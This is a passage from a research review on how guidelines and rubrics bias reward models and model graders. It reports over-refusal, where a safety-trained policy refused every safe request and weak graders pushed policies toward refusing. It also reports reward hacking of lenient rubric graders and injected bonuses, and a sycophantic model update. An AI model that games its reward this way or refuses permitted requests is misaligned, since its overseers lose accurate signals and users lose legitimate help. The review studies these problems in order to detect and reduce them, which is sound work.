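The third option is to keep all the labels and give the reward model the guideline as part of its input. It learns a score r(prompt, response, guideline) instead of r(prompt, response). The Bradley-Terry formula still works because both answers in a pair are judged under the same guideline. The reward model can learn that longer answers win under the old version and shorter ones under the new version, and use both batches to learn what the versions have in common. When training the policy, the developer gives the reward model only the new version.

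*Omni-Reward* (2025) applies a finer version of this idea to a benchmark for reward models by storing a written criterion with each preference. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on which output was better. Writing a usable criterion for each item is therefore a lot of work, even for a small expert team.

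If the reward model is trained on only two guideline versions, it may learn which scoring pattern goes with each text without learning what the instructions mean. It could then score answers well enough under the second version, but there would be no reason to expect sensible scores under a third.

If every answer labeled under the new version also comes from the newer model, the reward model can't distinguish whether the version mark refers to the guidelines or to the model that wrote the answers. Bridge items help here too, because they include answers from both models, labeled under both versions. Without them, the reward model might learn that shorter answers win only when the newer model wrote them.

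Developers who mark labels by guideline version need to track more than major revisions. In a shared chat room like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a ruling on an edge case could change how everyone labeled similar cases from that day on. The main document's version number would not show this change, so developers also need to date each label and keep a dated record of the rulings.

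## Does the bias go away when a model applies the rubric?

Any bias in the rubric remains when a model applies it, because the model works from the same document as human raters would. This matters more now because developers increasingly use a model grader's rubric score directly as the reward in training, with no human judgments in between.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe a method in which one model writes the rubrics and another applies them, with no human preference labels. GPT-5 writes a separate rubric for each prompt before training begins. During training, a second model judges whether a response meets each criterion, answering yes, part or no for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The reward combines the weighted average of these points with the results of code that checks requirements such as length limits, and with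 an overall score from the second model. The researchers include the overall score because criteria judged one at a time can miss how a response works as a whole, but they gradually reduce its weight during training.

When one model grades everything, its own tendencies affect every label, so the rater effect from Section 1 becomes a shared bias too. Writing a new rubric for each prompt doesn't fully avoid this, because one model writes all the rubrics from a shared template and may bias them all in the same direction.

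### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI are an early, well-documented case. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers break the safety policy into propositions, which are yes/no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's request.
2. A model grader judges each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number, φ.
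3. Rules rank the possible combinations, much like the 7-point scale for refusals in Section 2.
4. A model writes four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts. The researchers fit a weight w for each φ, with a penalty whenever a better response fails to beat a worse one by at least 1 point of total reward.
5. During training, the policy receives the sum of both rewards:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

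The reward model in this sum learned only from helpfulness comparisons. To test the method, Mu and colleagues trained one policy with these rules, one with human safety labels and one with neither. They themselves then judged the responses, without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
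| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a low value for either one pulls it down. It gives equal weight to refusing a safe request and producing an unsafe response. That weighting is a choice, and a developer who cared mainly about preventing disallowed content would prefer the policy trained on human labels. The policy without safety training also looks better here than on a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts, where only 69% of its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for the rule-based policy.

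### Were the human instructions vague?

The experiment mostly compared two ways of getting detailed rules into a policy, because the annotators in the human baseline also had detailed scoring guidelines and several months of experience with similar ones. The difference between 97.1 and 91.7 therefore doesn't show that precise rules work better than vague instructions.

Annotators rated four different responses to each prompt, but the instructions failed to say how often the responses to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model saw three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, the first policy refused every safe request in the evaluation.

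The researchers fixed the data by replacing one response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The score of 91.7 comes from the policy trained on the corrected data. As with Anthropic's red-teaming workers (Section 5), part of the problem was which responses people compared, and clearer judging criteria would not have solved that part. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalizes a refusal of a safe request whenever the policy produces one during training.

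The rules could also correct a biased reward model. When Mu and colleagues added them to the reward model trained on human safety labels, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized policy.

However, the grader can introduce its own bias. The smallest grader judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests, while their safety stayed about the same. The small graders' mistakes evidently pushed the policy towards refusal, and the policy learned from them as if they were part of the rules.

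Mu and colleagues say their method suits behavior that explicit rules can describe and a grader can easily judge, and would be harder to use for judging qualities such as how good an essay is. They also warn that moving feedback from people to models could magnify the models' biases. Because researchers who knew the policy extremely well judged the results, the scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's policy, which may not be what users need.

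### Models react more strongly to a change of definition

In the news article experiment from Section 3, Wessel and colleagues also gave the same 300 articles and 24 definitions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and collected 28,800 ratings. The table shows the largest difference in mean rating between any two definitions of the same kind of bias, on the 6-point scale.

| Raters | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
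|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

In 15 of the 16 comparisons, changing the definition moved the model's ratings about 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's. The exception was Llama's ratings of gender bias, which were close to the minimum under every definition.

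The definition also explained more of the variance in the models' ratings than in people's. For linguistic bias, it explained 17% for GPT-4o, 35% for Qwen and 4.4% for people. Disagreement between people hides much of the definition's effect in single ratings (Section 3), and there is far less disagreement when one model does the grading.

Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring their own broad idea of "bias" to the task, while models apply the wording more literally. They didn't test this explanation. A human rater's common sense may soften a badly written criterion, but human raters also sometimes ignore a good one, as Anthropic's workers did when they preferred replies with links that didn't work. If the explanation is right, a model would follow both kinds of criteria more closely, so both would have more effect on training.

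The direction of an effect can also depend on the model. Longer definitions of context bias raised Qwen's ratings and lowered Llama's by about the same amount, so a developer who tests a rubric's wording on one grader can't assume that the result holds for another. The reversals the paper describes in detail concern the length of a definition rather than its concept, so they don't show that changing the concept would move two models in opposite directions.

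Using a second model to check the first may not reveal the bias, because both could agree closely and still be far from human judgment. Ratings by GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with each other, while correlations between models and people ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Noise in the human ratings probably explains some of that gap, but all four models also rated the articles as less biased than people did, with averages of 2.09 to 2.45 against 3.11.

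### More detailed guidelines gave slightly worse results

*AIR* tested whether a longer, more detailed guideline reduces a grader's errors by having Llama 3.1 70B score responses under different prompts. The researchers turned each set of scores into preference pairs and trained copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on them with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

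| Instructions to the model grader | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Score one response at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Score two responses together, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two together, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two together, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two together, with detailed guidelines for the task and an explanation | 40.33 |

The model scored 34.03 before this training, so every prompt produced a large improvement. General guidelines made almost no difference, and replacing them with detailed ones lowered the score by 0.9. *AIR* attributes the drop to "artifacts in the checklist" that limit what the grader can consider.

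Language models wrote the detailed guidelines, so the result may reflect unchecked checklists more than detail itself. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, adjusted their prompts by hand until the grader agreed with human labels on a test set. In the earlier comparison from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, labels from a more detailed prompt matched human preferences slightly better. Some of the benchmarks in *AIR*, including WildBench, also rely on model graders, which may favor the same responses as a grader given no guidelines. The safest conclusion is that extra detail can hurt, so a developer has to test it.

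### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

A rubric can also be biased in what it covers even when every criterion is accurate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward should measure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

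When the weak grader made mistakes, it was usually too lenient. On science questions, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%. The policy learned to exploit this. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of the policy's newly gained credit early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak grader made them about seven times as often. For example, both gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or inferred a claim that the answer never stated. Averaging several graders would therefore probably leave some of these errors in place.

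The researchers then compared answers from before and after training with the strong grader. When the panel judged medical answers with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 in completeness but worsened by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

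This is close to the experiment missing from Section 3, except that models replace the human raters. The same judges compared the same answers under different written criteria. But the judges still had instructions when they worked without the rubric, since they also rated qualities such as conciseness, and naming a quality may draw attention to it. The researchers checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but not on which answer was better overall. The results show that the rubric can reverse a verdict, but not which verdict a patient would agree with.

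To look for an explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 13,000 rubric criteria by what the grader must check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a claim to be correct or something to be absent carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

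| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Be correct or avoid something | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

If these percentages reflect the weights, the first row added about 13 points to a 100-point score, while failing every criterion in the second row would have lowered it by only about 4. A policy could therefore ignore correctness and relevance wherever the rubric doesn't mention them and still raise its score considerably.

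The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Here a written rubric rewards policies for writing more, which the evidence on human raters in Section 6 could not establish. The evidence is still correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each setup only once. Rubrics written by people may be more balanced, but they still lean the same way. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, the corresponding shares are 76.1% and 22.5%.

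### Adding a known bias to the reward

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested causation more directly by adding a bias themselves. One model grader scored each response against its rubric. A second checked for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, self-praise, a blessing or a specific format, and added 0.5 to the reward if it found it. This bonus was large, since the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

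They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the four biases on two datasets, one on instruction following and one on health. In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the rubric score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect the feature was too rare in the answers from those two runs for the policy to discover it in time. This fits the result in Section 4 that training can't amplify a feature that never varies in the starting model's responses.

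The policy seemed to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature was already common in good answers. On the instruction dataset, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the policy began to exploit them at around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the policy didn't begin to exploit it until around step 478. So a policy may exploit a rubric that rewards something good answers often have, such as headings, sooner than one with an obviously odd criterion.

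The bias also reduced the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model to compare answers, some of the biased models matched or beat the unbiased one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader rewards some of the same habits. If so, evaluating with a model grader can miss a bias that came from training with one.

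*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect reward hacking by grading the same responses with the training grader and a stronger one from another model family, then looking for a growing gap between the two scores. A fixed bias in either grader shifts its scores by a constant amount throughout training, so only a change in the policy's responses can widen the gap. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), most existing remedies act during training and do not repair faults in the rubric itself.

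### Principles and rewards that produced verbal habits

Written standards can also lead a model to use phrases that nobody asked for, such as "valid, valued, and cared for", which Anthropic's over-trained model used (Section 5). When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, the model rejected the idea, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

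One principle favored friendliness. Reassurance is an easy way to sound friendly, so a small preference for it could have grown into a stock phrase, but Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did not trace the phrase to a particular principle.

Drawing a principle at random for each comparison made the reward model's scores more robust. When the grader reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability near 100%, and the model trained on its labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the label probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best.

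The formula from Section 1 shows why this limit could help. A 98% label corresponds to a reward difference of 3.9 and a 60% label to only 0.4, so a policy has much less to gain from any one feature. The limit shrinks good preferences as well as bad ones and doesn't change their direction. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues judged these remedies and the rewritten principles mostly by reading responses.

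OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how a habit spread. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Later models used such words even more, often in metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

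OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt.

It isn't clear that a rubric caused this. The Nerdy prompt was a written instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and a grader that looked for playfulness could easily have counted a goblin as playful. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward used written criteria or what kind of grader produced it. The case is better evidence of how far a small bias in a reward can spread than of how that bias began.

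The habit also outlasted the reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the examples it learned to imitate often mentioned goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to discourage them.

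## How can a bias shared by every rater be measured and reduced?

The spread of "goblin" was easy to measure because anyone can count a word. Most shared biases are harder to find, and labels collected under a single guideline can't reveal them. Suppose raters give an answer an average of 3.8 points. The answer may deserve 3.8, or it may deserve 3.5 and the guideline may add 0.3. Both explanations predict the same labels, so adding more raters who use the same guideline doesn't help distinguish them. Similarly, if longer answers win 62% of comparisons, they may be better or the guideline may favor them, and a reward model would fit the labels equally well in either case.

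Every label in the dataset was made under the same guideline, so no calculation on those labels alone can separate the guideline's effect from quality. To estimate the effect, researchers have to vary the guideline or compare the labels with an outside standard.

### Two guidelines for the same items

Researchers can vary the guideline by having randomly chosen raters judge the same items under a second one. In this invented example, each average comes from 100 ratings:

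| | Original guideline | Second guideline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with caveats | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Same answer without caveats | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

A researcher with only the first column might conclude that caveats make the answer 0.4 points better. The second column shows that this advantage depends on the guideline. The original guideline adds 0.1 points to both answers, which would cancel in a comparison, but the extra 0.4 points it adds to the answer with caveats would remain.

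If a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.6 and all ratings are independent, the standard error of the 0.4 estimate is 0.6 × √(4/100) = 0.12, and the 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.64. A real study would need many pairs of answers, because one pair may be unusual.

Each rater should see only one guideline, since people can't easily forget instructions they have read. Bridge items use the same design when a guideline changes (Section 7), but a developer can run this test at any time on a small share of the items.

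The test can't show which guideline is right. If the second guideline unfairly penalizes caveats, part of the 0.4-point difference is the second guideline's bias. If both guidelines give caveats an undeserved 0.2 points, the comparison doesn't detect that bias.

### Treating the guideline as a source of variance

Schools have a similar problem, because a student's essay score depends partly on who marked it and which question the student answered. Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to measure such influences. In this theory, a facet is any kind of condition that could have been different, such as the rater or the question. Researchers collect scores under several conditions of each facet, then split the variance of the scores into components. One component reflects real differences between students, and the others reflect the facets and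 their interactions. Researchers can use these components to predict how reliable a planned test would be.

Reliability depends on how people will use the scores. A question that is hard for everyone lowers all the scores but doesn't change the ranking, while a question that suits some students better than others changes both. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example with three tasks and two raters. Real differences between people have a variance of 0.25 and errors that affect the ranking have a variance of 0.09, so the reliability for ranking people is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. Differences in task difficulty and rater strictness add 0.03 to the error variance, which lowers the reliability of the scores themselves to 0.68.

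When AI outputs are rated, answers take the place of students, and the guideline can be a facet. Suppose the variance is 0.50 for real differences in quality, 0.09 for the guideline's uneven effect across answers, and 0.36 for the random error in one label.

| Labels for each answer | Error variance from guidelines | Error variance from raters | Reliability for ranking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
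| 5 raters, one guideline | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.76 |
| 20 raters, one guideline | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| 20 raters, split among four guidelines | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.93 |

With one guideline, reliability could never exceed 0.85, even with unlimited raters. But a project that used only one guideline would miss this limit, because its analysis would count the guideline's 0.09 as real differences between answers. With 20 raters, it would report a reliability of 0.59/(0.59 + 0.018) = 0.97. In educational measurement, a condition that affects the scores but never varies in the study is called a hidden facet.

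*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyzed essay scores from two human and seven AI raters, treating tasks and raters as random facets. If all the raters used one scoring rubric, the rubric would be a hidden facet. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) comes closer to treating the guideline as a facet. It scored every person with every combination of model, prompt template and format, which made it possible to estimate how much of the variance came from the template.

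The theory doesn't determine which conditions should vary. In *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), the investigator decides which prompts and raters the results should generalize to. If a developer only wants to apply its own policy, it can treat its guideline as the only one that counts, and the right figure is 0.97. If it wants a ranking that other reasonable guidelines would also support, the right figure is 0.82. This choice reflects the disagreement from Section 1 about whether a guideline can be wrong, and statistics can't settle it.

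### Checking labels against facts and outcomes

A shared bias can be measured with questions whose correct answers don't depend on any guideline. Suppose raters compare 400 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and the correct answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. They pick the correct answer 85% of the time when it is longer and 65% when it is shorter. By the equations used for the lawyers in Section 6, being longer adds 10 percentage points to an answer's chance of being picked, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 14.

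This test can measure a shared bias without using a second guideline, but it can't show whether the bias came from the guideline or from the raters' own habits. It also works only on questions with settled answers, so it can't show whether a guideline rewards too much caution or the wrong tone.

Experts can catch errors that ordinary raters miss, as Hosking and colleagues did in their study. The experts should judge without the project's guideline, or they may repeat its bias.

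Developers can also look at what happened to users, such as whether the code they received ran or whether they had to ask the same question again. Users' approval is a weaker check than these outcomes, since users in a small trial liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

### Finding out what the labels reward

These checks require a researcher to suspect a particular bias in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for finding the features that a preference dataset rewards without choosing them beforehand:

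1. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and take the difference between the two responses in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder expresses each difference as a combination of a few out of 32 features.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match.
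3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the features had large effects:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
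| LMArena, a public chatbot arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

A developer can compare its guideline with a list of the features that raters favored or rejected. Anthropic's instructions asked workers to reward humility, but responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected lost more often. This only suggests a mismatch, because the feature combines honest doubt with evasion. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before drawing conclusions.

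The effects are also only correlations. Three quarters of the Community Alignment participants were politically centrist or left-leaning, so they probably didn't object to sustainability itself. Movva and colleagues found that the responses tended to mention sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in answers to questions about the environment.

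Comparing datasets won't isolate the effect of a guideline, because datasets can also differ in how their responses were generated. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different preferences. PRISM drew responses from 21 models, which differed in whether they engaged with a topic. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, so those responses differed more in content.

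An audit can't detect a preference for a feature that never differs between the paired responses, even if the guideline rewards it. The first two steps need no labels, so a developer can use them to check whether the responses differ in the ways its guideline addresses before paying raters.

The method can also separate shared preferences from individual ones. For Community Alignment, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered to each annotator. Annotators differed most in their preferences about paragraphs and bulleted lists, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Overall, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. The annotators followed their own opinions, so raters can share a strong preference for a format even when no rubric asks for it.

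An audit would say more about guidelines if it used labels from the two-guideline experiment. The researcher could fit

log odds that A wins = a + b × z + d × z × G + c × (length of A − length of B)

where z is how much more of a feature response A has than response B, and G is 0 for raters with the original guideline and 1 for raters with the second. The coefficient b measures the preference for the feature under the original guideline, and d is how much the second guideline changes it. Because raters received their guidelines at random, d measures an effect of the documents. To study length bias, the researcher would treat length as one of the features.

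Some bias could still go unnoticed, because the features captured about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting which response won. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead uses a language model to write principles that explain the choices in a dataset. The principles resemble a guideline, so they are easy to compare with the real one. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

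They also tested whether correcting labels after an audit helps. In the LMArena data, they reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which users had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores barely changed. The experiment didn't train a policy, and it relied on the researchers' judgment that the users' votes were wrong.

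### What the audit of raters' working conditions adds

The audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose for stressed raters is only a plan so far, but several parts would also work for guidelines. One is their formula for the shift in a dataset:

share of raters who prefer A = share without the bias + f × δ

A labeling condition, such as a guideline, shifts the dataset's average label by f × δ, where f is the fraction of labels that raters produced under the condition and δ is how far the condition moves those labels on average. If it affects 20% of the labels and moves them by 15 points, the average shifts by 3 points, whether or not the raters' judgments are correlated. A guideline that everyone follows has f = 1, so it shifts the average by the full δ.

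One proposal is to look for changes that appear in many raters' labels at the same time, especially around events such as rubric updates. A new guideline should change labels suddenly on the day raters start using it, while fatigue would probably build up gradually. A study of rater stress would control for rubric changes, prompt topics and model versions. A guideline audit would control for time on task instead of rubric changes, and if a new model arrived on the same day as the new guideline, it would need other evidence to separate their effects.

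They also compare prompt categories, expecting stress to affect replies to people in distress more than replies to neutral questions. The same comparison can help test a guideline. A new rule about medical caution should change labels on medical questions but not on recipes. If labels on both changed equally, the rule would probably not be the cause. They would check their automated measures against human reference labels before using them, and drop any that agree too poorly.

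The parts about exposure to disturbing content and emotionally intense replies apply only to stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that measuring a model's outputs can't establish what caused them, and that doing so would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment. Such an experiment is easier for guidelines, because researchers can assign guidelines to raters at random, whereas putting raters under stress raises ethical problems.

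### Rotating examples and filling gaps

Some remedies change the document without first identifying the bias. One is to show each rater different examples (Section 2). Parmar and colleagues suggest drawing them from a varied pool that grows during collection. If a set of examples typically moves a rater's labels up or down by 0.3 points, the average label from five raters who see the same set will typically be off by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.3/√5, or about 0.13, if each rater sees a different set.

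Parmar and colleagues didn't test rotating examples. Their results suggest that just adding examples isn't enough, because the benchmarks in which workers overused a pattern tended to have more examples than average. If the pool of examples grows from workers' submissions, it could fill up with the pattern it is meant to make less common. Rotating examples also leaves the definitions and the order of priority unchanged.

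When a guideline states what to do in cases it used to leave open, the writers' decision replaces the raters' shared habits. The closest thing to a test of this is Anthropic's instruction to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones. The instruction probably changed its models' Elo scores, but Anthropic also changed its workforce (Section 7). Developers also have to notice that the guideline leaves a case open. Disagreement among raters may not reveal this, because raters with similar habits will agree. A feature audit might reveal it by finding a strong preference that the guideline doesn't mention.

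### Separating the criteria

If raters score each criterion separately, the developer can change the weights without collecting new labels. In the oven example from Section 2, the same scores produced different winners under different weights.

Scoring criteria separately can't fix a badly defined criterion or add a missing one. The scores may also be correlated, as they were in the Western Australian tests. A rubric can also hide real differences in quality along with any length bias, as may have happened in *JudgmentBench*.

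### Sampling among several wordings

Developers can also write several versions of an instruction and choose one at random for each label. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did this with the 16 principles for Anthropic's model grader. They reported that this made the reward model more robust but gave no measurements. In a separate stage, where a model revised its own replies, using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores.

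Suppose that all 16 wordings give reassuring replies an undeserved bonus of 0.3 in log odds, and that each wording adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single wording could give reassurance a large bonus or even a penalty. Sampling among all 16 gives a bonus of about 0.3, with a typical error of 0.1. The reward model becomes more predictable, but the shared bonus remains, and training can still amplify it (Section 4). Averaging reward models trained on the same comparisons doesn't remove the shared bonus either.

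All of Anthropic's principles asked for replies that were harmless, ethical or courteous. Only three mentioned helpfulness, and only three warned against preachy or overreactive replies. Models trained for too long on labels based on these principles still developed the scolding and stock phrases described in Section 5.

Paraphrasing a guideline probably adds little variety. In the experiment by Wessel and colleagues, changing the length of a definition moved people's ratings much less than changing the concept being defined. A developer would therefore do better to sample from guidelines that define a good answer differently.

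Guidelines are more likely to differ in their biases when people with different views write them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Averaging across guidelines can reduce the bias that differs between them, and the two-guideline experiment can detect it. Neither method works on an assumption that all the writers share, which only a check from outside the guidelines could expose.
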